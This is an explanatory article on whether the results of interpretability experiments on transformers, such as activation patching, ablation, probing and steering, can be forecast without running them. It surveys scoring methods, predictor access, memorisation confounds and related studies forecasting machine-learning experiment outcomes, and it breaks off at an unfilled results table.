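# Predicting the Results of Interpretability Experiments on Neural Networks Without Running Them

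## The experiments, the predictor and what counts as not running them

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic on lists of numbers. Training adjusts the constants in that arithmetic, called weights, until the outputs fit a large body of examples. People don't choose the weights by hand, so they don't start out knowing what any part of the finished network does. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use the term "interpretability gap" for the difference between what models can do and what people understand of how they do it.

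Researchers try to close the gap by experiment. They switch off part of the network and watch the output, copy internal numbers from one run into another, train a small classifier on those numbers, or push them in some direction to see if the behaviour changes accordingly. Someone could, in principle, have written down the result of each experiment beforehand. Could a system forecast those results reliably without running the experiments?

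The target model is the network under study, and the predictor is the system that forecasts the result of an experiment on it. The predictor may be another network, a copy of the target or a plain formula. A forecast is a probability or a number that the predictor commits to before it knows the result. AI alignment researchers, who work on getting AI systems to do what people intend, would like such forecasts because they can imagine far more experiments than they can run. No single study seems to have tested the whole question. Each tests part of it, usually with a predictor that had some help, so readers need to know exactly what the experiment was and what help the predictor had.

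### From "Paris" to "France"

Most of the experiments concern transformers, the network design behind ChatGPT and Claude. Suppose a transformer receives the prompt "Paris is the capital of". It first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words (five here, if each word is one token), and looks up a vector for each, typically a list of a few thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each made up of an attention block and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). The attention block consists of several heads working in parallel. Each head brings a transformed mixture of information from the current and earlier token positions to the current one. Without attention, the vector at "of" would contain no information about "Paris". The MLP works on each position separately, multiplying the vector by a matrix, applying a nonlinear function and multiplying the result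 by another matrix.

Both blocks add their output to the vector that was already there. Leaving out a rescaling step called layer normalisation, as Barez and colleagues do in their notation, the update at layer ℓ and token position t is

h(ℓ, t) = h(ℓ−1, t) + Attn(ℓ, t) + MLP(ℓ, t)

Researchers call this running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the network multiplies the vector at the final position by one more matrix to get a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. If the model has learned the relevant geography, "France" gets the highest probability.

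An activation is any vector the network computes on a given input, such as h(ℓ, t) or the output of a single head or MLP. Unlike the weights, activations change from prompt to prompt.

A transformer sums its components' outputs, but this doesn't make forecasting easy. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) show in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* that each component's output makes a separable contribution to the logits, but this covers only the direct path. Every later layer also takes the sum as its input and responds to it nonlinearly, so a change at layer 5 alters what layers 6 and upwards add. Some later components even compensate for a damaged earlier one, which Ferrando and colleagues list among the reasons such experiments are hard to interpret.

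### Four experiments

Activation patching is the experiment with the best-developed forecasting literature, and Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, supply an example simple enough to carry through. Run the target on "Rome is the capital of" and save the activation at some layer and token. Then run it on "Paris is the capital of", but at that layer and token overwrite the activation with the one from Rome, and let the rest of the computation proceed. Does the answer change, and if so, to "Italy"? Written out,

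effect = d( M(x), M(x; h(ℓ, t) ← h′(ℓ, t)) )

where M(x) is the target's output on the Paris prompt, h′ is the activation from the Rome prompt, and d measures how far apart two outputs are. The crudest d is a yes or no: did the most likely next token change? Li and colleagues train their predictors to state that, together with the content of the new answer, and do not ask for a numerical score.

A finer measure is the logit difference, here the logit of "France" minus the logit of "Italy". Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, patch in the opposite direction. They start from a "corrupted" prompt, restore one activation from the "clean" prompt, and report how much of the lost logit difference (LD) comes back:

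normalised effect = (LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted)

A value of 1 means the single activation brought back the whole behaviour, and 0 means it did nothing.

Some patches have results that follow from the definitions alone. Patching the residual stream at the position of "Paris" before the first layer is the same as giving the network the Rome prompt. Patching it at "of" after the last layer must produce the Rome prompt's output. Patching it at "capital" before the first layer changes nothing, because the two prompts have the same vector there. Predicting these results requires understanding the set-up but no knowledge of the particular network. The uncertain results are in the middle of the grid of layers and positions, where information about "Rome" may or may not have moved from its own position to the position of the answer.

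Ablation asks what happens without a component. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, write the result as

Δ(M, A) = P(M without A) − P(M)

where A is the component, say one attention head, and P is the average loss, a measure of how far the outputs stray from those of the intact model. In the running example one might replace a head's output with zeros and measure how much probability "France" loses. The phrase "without A" hides a choice, since the later layers need some vector in that place.

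Probing leaves the computation alone. The researcher collects activations at one layer for many inputs, labels each input with a property (is this city in Europe?), and fits a small classifier, commonly

probability of "yes" = σ(w · h + b)

where w is a learned direction, b a constant and σ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The result is the accuracy on inputs held back from the fitting. A flexible enough probe can learn the task by itself, so Ferrando and colleagues describe control tasks with randomised labels as a baseline. They also stress that a highly accurate probe shows a correlation, and gives no evidence that the network uses the information.

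Steering adds a direction to the activations in order to shift behaviour:

new h(ℓ, t) = h(ℓ, t) + α v

The steering vector v is often the mean activation on examples of one behaviour minus the mean on examples of another, and α sets the strength. The result is a change in behaviour, for instance in the share of responses that a judge assigns to some category at each value of α. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) gives an unusually complete recipe. It subtracts the average activation on all other items from the average on items labelled "derail", scales the difference to unit length, and adds α times the result at layer 40 and at every token position. The model always takes its most likely token, so any difference between outputs comes from α alone, and a run at α = 0 serves as the control. Half of the 100 items are used to make the vector and the other half to test it. These details specify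 a single experiment, so a predictor could commit to a number for its result.

### Why the details belong in the question

The question "Does patching Rome into Paris change the answer?" is too vague to forecast. At a minimum, it has to name the component, the layer, the token, the replacement value, the metric and the inputs. Zhang and Nanda tested how much such choices matter by repeating known experiments and changing one choice at a time, and the conclusions changed considerably. Their models had up to 6 billion parameters, which is small by present standards.

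Earlier work on factual recall in GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI model, corrupted the prompt by adding random Gaussian noise to the vectors of the subject's name. Restoring MLP activations then brought the fact back, with the effect peaking around layer 16. Zhang and Nanda tested factual recall in the same model on 145 pairs of prompts like the Paris and Rome pair. When they swapped in another real name instead of adding noise, the peak no longer stood out. Across settings, adding noise gave peaks two to five times as high as swapping names. They suspect that the noise puts the network in a state that never occurred in training, and offer tentative evidence for this.

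The metric also mattered. They compared the effects at the last token of the subject's name with those at its middle tokens. With swapped names, the ratio was 4.33 when they measured the probability of the right answer and 1.22 when they measured the logit difference. With noise, the corresponding ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the metric determined which tokens looked more important.

The probability metric missed one head in GPT-2 small for a purely arithmetical reason. On sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", head 10 in layer 11 makes the right name, "Mary", less likely. In the corrupted runs, the probability of the right name averaged only 0.03, and since a probability cannot go below zero, no patch could lower it by more than that on average. The threshold for counting a head as important was −0.027. This head scored −0.022, so the probability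 metric missed it, though the logit difference detected it. A predictor that used accurate information about this head to forecast "important" would have been wrong under probability and right under logit difference.

Patching several adjacent layers together also had a larger effect than the sum of patching each one alone, with peaks 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high for windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers. In the sentences about John and Mary, corrupting the second "John" hid most of the three heads that copy the answer, while corrupting the other two names revealed all three heads under almost every technique.

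Li and Janson do for the replacement value what Zhang and Nanda did for corruption and metric. The common options are

- zero
- the component's mean over the task's inputs
- its value on another input drawn at random (resample ablation)
- its own value with Gaussian noise added
- its value on a matched "neutral" input (counterfactual ablation).

To these they add the constant that does the least damage, which they call optimal ablation and find by gradient descent. Their reasoning is that a replacement can hurt in two ways. It deletes what the component had to say about the input, and it may also "spoof" the later layers, by making them treat the input as a different one or by handing them a combination they never saw in training. Only deletion measures the component's importance. (The Rome patch is spoofing on purpose.)

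On the John and Mary task, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation for the median component, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. They attribute all of the excess to spoofing. The measured importance of a head can therefore differ by a factor of nine depending on the ablation method. The ranking of components also changes. The ranking under zero ablation correlates at 0.590 with the ranking under counterfactual ablation, compared with 0.907 for optimal ablation. For forecasting, zero is known in advance, but the mean and the optimal constant can be computed only after running the target many times. A predictor that has not seen them is forecasting the effect of inserting an unknown vector.

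Even "the mean" needs a definition. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) takes a separate mean at each token position, over the corrupted inputs long enough to have that position. For positions beyond the end of the longest corrupted input, it uses the mean over all positions.

The direction of an intervention is also easy to forget. Suppose either of two heads can carry "Paris" to the end of the prompt on its own. Overwriting one head in the Paris run changes nothing, because the other still works, but restoring one in the Rome run brings back "France" completely. If the network needs both heads, overwriting one removes "France" and restoring one changes nothing. These problems continued after 2023. *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery* (2025) cites a 2024 finding that scores for how well a circuit, a subset of the network's parts, accounts for a behaviour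 vary with component type, ablation value, token positions and direction. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) likewise describes the circuit that researchers discover as dependent on how they define the graph, choose the variables and measure faithfulness.

This affects the predictor's training as well as its evaluation. A predictor that learns the published claim that middle MLP layers store facts is also learning a result that depends partly on the use of Gaussian noise in the experiments.

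### Scoring a forecast

The natural score for a yes-or-no result is the Brier score, the average of (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability that the answer changes and o is 1 if it did and 0 if not. Lower is better, and the score favors probabilities that the evidence supports. When the predictor gives only a yes or no, researchers often use F1, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Precision is the fraction of patches flagged as changing the answer that did change it, and recall is the fraction of patches that changed the answer that were flagged. Li and colleagues report macro F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for "changed" and "unchanged".

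For numerical results, forecasts can be scored with two measures that Barez and colleagues give for methods that estimate the effects of interventions. These are the correlation between estimated and measured effects and the average absolute error. A predictor that doubles every effect has a perfect correlation but a large error. Rank correlation is nearly all that matters for finding the ten heads most worth a closer look, but the size of the effect matters for judging whether removing a head would make the model unsafe.

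These scores can only be interpreted against a baseline. Suppose that 90% of patches leave the answer unchanged. A predictor that always says "no change" is then right 90% of the time, though it has learned nothing about any particular patch. Its Brier score is 0.10, or 0.09 if it always gives a 10% chance of change, and either could look good without a baseline. Its macro F1 is poor, about 0.47, because its F1 is 0.95 for "unchanged" but 0 for "changed".

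Li and colleagues deal with this by sampling changed and unchanged cases evenly at each token position and block of layers, which also prevents a predictor from scoring well by guessing from the location alone. This is a fair test of skill, but the score does not show how useful a predictor would be in practice. A predictor that is right on 80% of both kinds of case would still be right 80% of the time on a grid where only one patch in ten causes a change. Always answering "no change" would be right 90% of the time on that grid, and fewer than a third of the patches the predictor flags would cause a change. It could still be useful for deciding where to look first, but nobody should rely on its prediction for an individual patch.

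### What the predictor may see

"Without running the experiment" can mean at least three things. "No activations seen" means that the predictor receives no vector that the target computed, though it may receive results that others obtained by running the target. "No run at all" means that no run of the target contributed to anything the predictor receives. "Not this run" means that people may have run the target any number of times, with or without interventions, as long as nobody has carried out this particular intervention on these particular inputs. The table lists the kinds of access a predictor might have, with the Paris and Rome patch as the experiment.

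| What the predictor has | In the Paris and Rome case | Sees the target's activations? | Rests on runs of the target? | Has this run taken place? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | A description of the patch, and published work on other networks | No | No | No |
| Past results on this target | Outcomes of earlier patches, such as Madrid into Lisbon | No | Yes, earlier ones | No |
| Other models | The outcome of the same patch on a different network | No | No | No |
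| Ordinary activations of the target | The vectors from the plain Paris and plain Rome runs | Yes | Yes, without intervention | No |
| Gradients | Those vectors, and how fast the logit difference responds to small changes in each | Yes | Yes, forwards and backwards | No |
| Weights, read but not executed | The file of parameters, and statistics computed from it | No | No | No |
| Weights, with enough computation to execute them | The same file, and the means to do the arithmetic | If it chooses | If it chooses | If it chooses |

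The rows cannot be ranked on a single scale. A predictor with only the weights meets the strictest standard in every respect, yet it has all the information that determines the answer. It is uncertain only because it has not done the computation, and philosophers call this logical uncertainty. A predictor with only text lacks that information. However, a language model that has read the literature may have read about the target, in which case it belongs in the row below text alone.

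The description of an experiment can also leak information. It can identify an activation with a phrase, such as "the activation from the Rome prompt at layer 10", or include the several thousand numbers that make up the activation. Li and colleagues give their predictor the numbers, inserted into the question as if they were one more word. Their study therefore tests forecasting under "not this run" and leaves open how well the same predictor would do with only the phrase.

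The right standard depends on the purpose. If the aim is to save computing time, "not this run" is enough, provided the forecast takes less computing time than the experiment. Testing whether general knowledge of neural networks has become good enough to predict their internals requires "no run at all".

### Three borderline cases

A predictor that holds the weights and reasons at length before answering could multiply the matrices in its written reasoning, insert the Rome vector at the right place, continue to the last layer and read off "Italy". This would count as running the experiment, even though nobody loaded the target onto a chip in the usual way, because the predictor's working would contain all the vectors that the target would have computed. For large targets this is impractical. A forward pass takes roughly two arithmetic operations per weight per token, so five tokens through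 a model of 8 billion weights take some 80 billion operations, far more than any system could write out. It is quite possible for the toy networks with a few hundred weights that interpretability researchers like to study, so an impressive score there would need checking for it. The boundary is also blurred. Rounding the weights to fewer digits still counts as running the experiment. Computing three layers exactly and guessing the rest is a partial run, and the computed layers should be identified when the results are reported.

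A predictor might also run a smaller sibling of the target, a network from the same developer with the same design and similar training data but fewer weights. It performs the Paris and Rome patch on the sibling and forecasts the same result for the target. Read literally, all three standards count this as running nothing, because the predictor never computes any of the target's vectors. But it has still run an experiment on the sibling and used compute to do so. Its forecast is that the result will transfer to the target. Somebody has to decide what "the same patch" means, because layer 40 of an 80-layer target has no exact counterpart in a 32-layer sibling, and there is no reason to expect head 10 to do the same thing in both networks. If the forecast succeeds, it is evidence that the two networks are alike in this respect. Such a predictor belongs in the row for other models, with the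 compute for the sibling's run included.

The fine-tuned copy is the hardest case to classify, and it is the one Li and colleagues use. They freeze the target and train a copy of it on the outcomes of patching experiments until the copy can answer questions about new ones. The question contains the Paris prompt, and the copy processes it with weights that began as the target's, so the vectors it computes probably resemble the target's ordinary activations on that prompt. Although the target has formally not run, the predictor therefore has something close to the fourth row of the table, which it computes itself, in addition to the Rome vector that the researchers give it.

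The copy has not obviously performed the patch, because the Rome vector enters at its first layer as part of a question and does not overwrite the Paris vector at layer ℓ. Training might conceivably have taught the copy to perform something like the substitution internally, but the only way to find out would be to do interpretability on the predictor. Li and colleagues can measure whether being a copy helps without examining the predictor's internals. They train a different model on the same outcomes and compare it with the copy. They call the advantage they are looking for privileged access.

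## Forecasting from general knowledge of the field

A language model can also try to predict an experiment's result without any of the help the fine-tuned copy gets, using only a written description of the experiment and what it learned in training. Frontier models have read many interpretability papers, so they may have some chance of succeeding. But a correct prediction could come from three different sources.

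The predictor may recall the result because somebody already ran the experiment on the same network and published it. It may also guess from what is common in the field. The same few mechanisms keep appearing in interpretability papers, so "some head copies the answer from earlier in the prompt" is a reasonable guess for many tasks. Or it may infer the result from facts about the target network, such as its depth or training data. If nobody has studied the network, the predictor has no result to recall. It can still guess, but the guess would be the same for every network, so predicting how two such networks differ requires inference.

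### Remembering the answer

Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, ran into the recall problem while evaluating an automated researcher. They built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model from 2025. The agent receives 20 prompts for a task and a list of the components that matter for it. It takes the components one at a time, proposes a few hypotheses about each, runs experiments and revises. It can patch activations, look up where a head attends, and use the logit lens, which turns an intermediate vector into token probabilities as if it came from the last layer. GPT-5 then judges which of the published descriptions the agent's description matches. The six tasks all come from earlier papers:

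| Task | What the target has to do | Target | Components | Published roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification (IOI) | Finish the John and Mary sentences | GPT-2 Small | 18 heads | 6 |
| IOI | The same | Pythia-160M | 14 heads | 7 |
| Greater-Than | Give a later year than the one in the prompt | GPT-2 Small | 8 heads, 4 MLPs | 2 |
| Acronyms | Complete an acronym | GPT-2 Small | 8 heads | 3 |
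| Colored Objects | Name the colour of an object in a list | GPT-2 Medium (GPT-2 XL in an appendix) | 27 heads | 3 |
| Entity Tracking | Say which object is in a given box | LLaMA-7B | 64 heads | 4 |

Over 6,382 tool calls, the agent's answers matched the published descriptions fairly often, but not consistently. A simpler version, in which Claude read one fixed batch of results and answered in a single pass, did about as well.

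All of this allows the predictor to run experiments, so it doesn't test forecasting from text alone. Haklay and colleagues also asked Claude to describe the IOI circuit from memory, without tools. Its answer listed heads 9.9, 9.6 and 10.0 (head 9 in layer 9, and so on) as the ones that copy the right name, and 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 as the ones that suppress the repeated name, then covered the rest of the circuit. This is enough detail to forecast an ablation. GPT-5, the judge, also described the circuit from memory, but less accurately. It gave 7.6 and 7.9 as the suppressing heads and wrongly credited the work to Anthropic.

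This was not apparent from watching the agent work. Claude never mentioned that it recognised the task, mostly described the heads in its own words, and still got some of them wrong. The one exception was that the single-pass version called head 9.9 a "name mover", which is the original paper's term.

A forecast recalled from the literature can also be only as accurate as the literature. Head 2.6 of Pythia-160M is described there as a "previous-token head", but when Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary texts, the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. In the entity-tracking circuit, 40 heads share the label "value fetcher", which means a head that finds the right object and copies it to the end of the prompt. Across 500 examples, head 15.5 attended most to the right object 90% of the time, and head 14.13 did so 2% of the time. A predictor relying on the label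 would make the same forecast for both heads.

Knowing a head's role is also not enough to predict the size of an effect. According to the agent's write-up, removing head 9.9 lowered the probability of the right name by only 0.08 to 0.16. Someone who knew only that 9.9 is a leading name mover would probably have predicted a larger drop. The likely reason, which GPT-5's recollection includes, is that a backup head takes over when the main ones fail.

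Haklay and colleagues' measurements, which they use to grade the agent, also show how well the published roles of heads predict the result of an experiment that isn't in the paper. They swapped weights between pairs of heads, first the weights that determine where a head attends and then those that determine what it copies. If two heads do the same job, the swap should hardly change the output. They scored each grouping of heads with the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is positive when heads are closer to their own group than to the nearest other group. The published groupings scored between 0.02 and 0.21 on five tasks, and random groupings scored between −0.28 and −0.18. Knowing the literature therefore helps to forecast a new intervention, but not much on Colored Objects, where the score was 0.02 and heads with the same published role were barely more interchangeable than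 heads with different ones.

### Guessing the mechanism

The result was different for entity tracking, which uses prompts like "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q ... Box F contains the". Every time Haklay and colleagues asked about this circuit, Claude said it didn't recognise it, then described how such a circuit would have to work. Some heads would tie each object to its box, others would carry that information forward, and late heads would attend back to the right object and copy it. The published analysis found broadly the same mechanism.

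Claude suggested that circuits of this kind do their early processing in layers 0–3, move information in layers 4–7 and retrieve the answer in layers 8–11. The question didn't name the target model, so Claude can't have inferred these layers from facts about it. They fit a 12-layer network like GPT-2 Small. The target, LLaMA-7B, has 32 layers, and all 40 value fetchers are in layers 14 to 29, so anyone who had used the guess to decide which heads to ablate would have missed all of them.

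If Claude had known which network it was forecasting, it could have stretched its layer ranges to fit, but this would have helped only a little. LLaMA-7B has 1,024 heads, 32 in each layer, and a head picked at random is a value fetcher 3.9% of the time. Knowing the exact range of layers raises that to 7.8%. The remaining uncertainty is about the head's number within its layer. These numbers are arbitrary, because shuffling the heads in a layer, along with their weights, doesn't change the function the network computes. General knowledge of neural networks therefore can't reveal which of the 32 it is.

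Guesses are more likely to be right on coarser questions, which can make a predictor look knowledgeable. Haklay and colleagues point out that researchers have documented only a small set of behaviours, so there are few hypotheses to choose from. In a benchmark from *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026), agents assign one of five role labels to each of 163 components. Always answering "mapper", the most common label, would be right for 72 of them, or 44%. The agents, which could run experiments, scored between 67% and 79%.

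### Scrambling the evidence

Was Claude reciting when it analysed the IOI circuit with tools? Haklay and colleagues tested this by corrupting the results that the tools returned:

result shown = (1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

The shuffled result contains the same numbers in random order, so for attention, the weights are assigned to the wrong tokens. There were three runs at each of α = 0, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1. For both versions of the system, accuracy hardly changed up to α = 0.7 and fell substantially above it. If Claude were working from memory, bad data shouldn't have affected accuracy.

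The fall means that Claude was relying on the data. The flat stretch before it is harder to interpret, because Claude may have filled the gaps from memory or may still have seen the real pattern under the noise. Haklay and colleagues leave both possibilities open, but the second is quite plausible. In one prompt, head 9.9 put 0.87 of its attention on "Ryan", the right answer. At α = 0.6, "Ryan" keeps about 0.35 and some random token gets about 0.52, so the highest peak in this prompt is on the wrong token. But Claude starts with ten prompts. If each is shuffled separately, the false peak lands somewhere different every time, while the smaller real one is always on the person who should receive the gift, and a careful reader could spot that pattern. At α = 0.9, the real peak is down to 0.09 and probably lost in the noise.

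Running the same noise levels on a task that Claude doesn't remember would help settle the matter. If the flat stretch were just as long, memory wouldn't be needed to explain it.

The drop at α = 1 also doesn't show how Claude would do with no data, because fully shuffled results are misleading evidence presented as real. A predictor given no data might instead rely on its memory of the circuit and do very well.

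### What a fair test would need

Searches of preprints up to October 2026 turn up no study in which a language model forecasts the result of an ablation, patch or probe from a written description and the forecast is scored against the measured result. Li and colleagues come closest, but they trained their predictors on patching results from the target model itself. The gap is strange because researchers already have thousands of measured effects, so the test would take little extra work.

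The hard part is making sure the predictor isn't recalling results it has already seen. One way is to test it on results published after its training data ends. *FIRE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents rediscover published findings, compares scores on papers from before and after each model's cutoff date, within the same level of difficulty. This would expose heavy memorisation, but it's a coarse check because cutoff dates are approximate, outsiders don't know what is in the training data, and each group has few tasks.

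Another way is to ask for the answer without providing tools. *TwinLab-Bench* (2026), which has agents investigate simulated laboratories, includes a session of this kind. Claude Opus 5.5 recalled the published conclusion for none of the tasks and could work out the answer without data for only two. The benchmark also changes the hidden truth about a laboratory without changing a word of the task description, so a model that repeats the source's answer from memory fails. A very easy equivalent in interpretability is to renumber the heads as described above. The network behaves just as before, but a predictor that answers "9.9" from memory is wrong.

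A question that tests whether a model remembers a paper has to ask for something that even an excellent forecaster couldn't work out, such as who wrote the paper or an attention head's index. A common check asks for the result instead. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) has a model state a paper's effect size without seeing the data, and flags the paper if the answer is within 0.05 standard deviations of the published value. This is sensible when the model's job is to recompute the effect from data, but in a forecasting test it would throw out every accurate forecast, because the model is supposed to answer without data.

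The best targets would be ones nobody has published anything about. Khan and colleagues come close with 84 small transformers, each built to run a known program and then retrained so that its weights look more natural. They left out two IOI networks because of the recall problem. For a realistic case, they chose a circuit in Llama-3-8B that adds three numbers. It was published after the reported training cutoffs of the commercial models in the study. Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly described 8 of the circuit's 10 components, GPT-5.4 described 6, and Gemini 3.1 Pro described only 1.

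Those agents could also run experiments. Khan and colleagues removed the stage in which the agent observes a component and, separately, the stage in which it tests its hypothesis, but never both together. They came closest to a text-only run by accident, when they gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, 31 of the tasks without a prescribed workflow. It worked out 4 of them from the example inputs and outputs without loading the network. Giving a predictor the same descriptions and no tools would turn this benchmark into a forecasting test.

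### Forecasts of machine-learning experiments

There is much better evidence on predicting experiments that change how researchers train or run a model, where the result is usually a benchmark score. These are not interpretability experiments, because nobody looks inside the network. They are relevant because the predictor still has to commit to the result of a computation from a description of it.

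In June 2025, Wen, Si and colleagues tested whether language models could predict which of two competing methods from conference papers wins on more benchmarks (*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*). Each of the 1,585 test pairs included at least one idea from after the models' cutoff. Without special training, frontier models of the time did no better than chance, even with a tool for retrieving older papers. GPT-4.1 got about 52%. An answer that flipped when the two ideas swapped places counted as wrong, so these scores may slightly understate the models' ability. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs raised its score to 77%. On 45 pairs from language research, the fine-tuned model scored 64.4%, against 48.9% for the majority vote of five experts. It scored 63.6% on a small set of unpublished ideas, which it could not have recalled from training.

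By October 2026, untuned models could do a harder task, predicting a machine-learning solution's score after a change to its code. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, had three models propose and carry out 288 changes to solutions for eight old Kaggle competitions, which are public machine-learning contests. In half the cases the model tried to worsen the score, so that the set would include many changes in each direction. Five models then predicted the new score from the task, the current code and its score, the proposed change and the edited lines. Removing failed runs and unusable predictions left 269 of the 288 changes.

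| Predictor | R² | Right direction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 82% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 78% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 76% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 72% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 69% |

R² here is the squared correlation between predicted and actual changes, so the best model's predictions account for about half the variation. Scores varied widely between tasks. Opus 5.5 ranged from 0.94 on classifying toxic comments to 0.39 on dog breeds, and Astra from 0.81 on one task to 0.02 on another. More reasoning helped the strongest models. Opus 5.5 rose from 0.35 at its lowest reasoning setting to 0.49 at its highest.

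All five underestimated large changes. When an idea improved the score by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 had typically predicted about 1.2. Any forecaster with incomplete information will show this pattern, though Bansal and colleagues treat it as a calibration problem. If each forecast is the average result given what the forecaster knows, regressing predicted changes on actual changes gives a slope equal to R², which here would be 0.49. The slope for Opus 5.5 was 0.61, so each standard deviation of predicted change came with an average of about 0.8 of actual change (0.49 / 0.61). Users of these forecasts should therefore shrink them a little, even though they look too small.

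If predictions and outcomes follow a joint normal distribution, R² also determines how much is gained by picking the idea with the highest forecast. When both are measured in standard deviations from their averages, an idea with forecast z has an expected result of r × z, where r is the correlation between predictions and outcomes. Among n ideas, the highest forecast and the best result are on average the same amount m above their means. Picking the idea with the highest forecast therefore gains r × m on average, which is a share r = √R² of the best idea's gain. That share is 70% for Opus 5.5 and 36% for Kimi K3.

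These predictions may have come from recall, guessing or inference. The ideas were new, but the competitions are old and public, so the predictors could have read which methods do well on them. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that looks more like inference. A proposed change involved a variant of Muon, a method for updating weights during training. Similar changes had mostly helped elsewhere, and a simple statistical method that averages the most similar past experiments predicted an improvement of 0.018 in the error measure. Claude Opus 5 had no past experiments to consult, but it did have the training recipe, which already used Muon. It predicted a worsening of 0.035, and the measured worsening was 0.036.

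Wang and colleagues used 2,653 experiments on training and running language models to test how well language models could rank proposed changes by their results. When Opus 5 had only descriptions of the set-up and the changes, its rankings had an average rank correlation of 0.506 with the true rankings across five settings. When it also had records of earlier experiments from the same setting, the average was 0.774. Across 13 language models on one test set, correlations ranged from −0.362 to 0.621 without records and from 0.638 to 0.896 with them, so the worst model with records did better than the best one without them. On a task on speeding up a model's output, Opus 5 had a rank correlation of 0.54 without records, but its speed predictions were off by an average of 13.19 tokens per second, ten times its error with records.

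*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) provides a scale for judging errors of this kind. Its predictors forecast the scores of 1,173 experiments and could see earlier results from the same series, so they weren't forecasting from text alone. Jaffe and Sherburn divided each error by the typical change between consecutive experiments. On this scale, always predicting the last score gives an error of 0.608, and always predicting the best score so far gives 0.561. They also reran 24 experiments nine times each with different random seeds, and estimated that even a perfect predictor would have an error of at least 0.211. The best models' errors are about halfway between 0.608 and 0.211.

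### From training runs to ablations

Accuracy should vary between kinds of interpretability experiment too. If one model can be excellent on comments and mediocre on dog breeds, then a good record on ablations in GPT-2 Small would be weak evidence about probes in a much larger network. It also seems safe to expect better forecasts of an effect's direction than of its size, though the direction is often trivial to predict for ablations because removing a useful part usually hurts performance. That rule gets the interesting exceptions wrong, such as head 11.10 in GPT-2 Small, which makes the right name less likely.

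The 70% figure probably doesn't carry over, because effects inside networks are often heavily concentrated in a few components. Suppose two heads out of a thousand produce the whole effect, in equal shares, and a predictor identifies only one of them. Its R² is 0.50, almost the same as that of Opus 5.5. No head has a larger effect than its top pick, but it has missed half the mechanism.

Ablating a fixed network on fixed inputs gives the same result every time, apart from rounding, so better forecasts could in principle remove all of the prediction error. In *TasteVal*, by contrast, the error has a floor because two training runs of the same idea end with different scores.

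For forecasting, the biggest difference between interpretability experiments and other machine learning experiments is how much a written description conveys. People have often tried averaging the predictions of two models and written about the results, but "ablate head 14.13" means almost nothing to a predictor who doesn't remember that particular head. Probes are easier to describe. Any competent language model needs to represent whether a city is in Europe, so a predictor who knows nothing about individual heads could still reasonably bet that a probe will find this property in the middle layers. Text-only forecasts should therefore do better on probes, and on interventions that affect whole layers, than on single components, though nobody seems to have checked this.

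A model that learned from published papers may also expect too many large effects, because researchers seldom write up the hundreds of attention heads that did nothing. Records of every experiment, including those that found no effect, would correct this. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, giving a model such records helped more than replacing it with a better model.

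## Training a predictor on a model's past results

Researchers can put records of earlier experiments in a predictor's prompt, as in Wang and colleagues' comparison, or train the predictor on them. Li and colleagues fine-tuned their predictors on thousands of patching results. The predictors scored well, with a macro F1 of 80 out of 100 for whether a patch changes the answer, but it is less clear how much of this comes from knowledge of the target's internals.

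### Building the training set

The sentences come from CounterFact, a collection of simple facts, each with a subject, a relation and an object. In the Paris and Rome example, both prompts also include an instruction to answer with France, Spain, UK, Italy, Egypt or "unknown", so they differ only in the city.

Li and colleagues don't patch one layer at a time. They divide the target into four blocks, of eight layers each in Llama-3.1-8B (a Meta model) and nine each in Qwen3-8B (an Alibaba model). At one token, they average the activations from the Rome run over a block:

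v = average of h′(ℓ, t) over the layers ℓ in the block

They then run the Paris prompt and overwrite the activation at that token with v in every layer of the block. Larger patches change the answer more often, which gives the predictor enough positive cases to learn from, and a single vector describes each patch. But patching a whole block makes the experiment coarse. The target never computes the average v itself, and a correct forecast about an eight-layer patch doesn't show which layer or head matters.

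The predictor receives a question containing the Paris prompt, the layers, the token and the vector v. The question has five alternative wordings, which describe the experiment as "adding" a feature or steering towards it, although it overwrites the old activation. A predictor can learn the intended meaning during training, but anyone giving the same questions to an untrained model should correct the wording first.

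The right answer is a short sentence, for example that the output would change to "Italy" or remain "France". Training minimises

loss = −E[ log p(answer | Paris prompt, token, layers, v) ]

where p is the probability that the predictor gives to the correct sentence and E is the average over all patches in the training set. Li and colleagues score only the sentence that the predictor produces, so the results don't show whether its probabilities are well calibrated.

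### The patching results

They report macro F1 for the labels "changed" and "unchanged". They also report content match, the percentage of cases in which the predictor names the right final answer, and exact match, which requires both the label and the final answer to be right.

| Target | Predictor | Gets the vector? | Exact match | Has-changed F1 | Content match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
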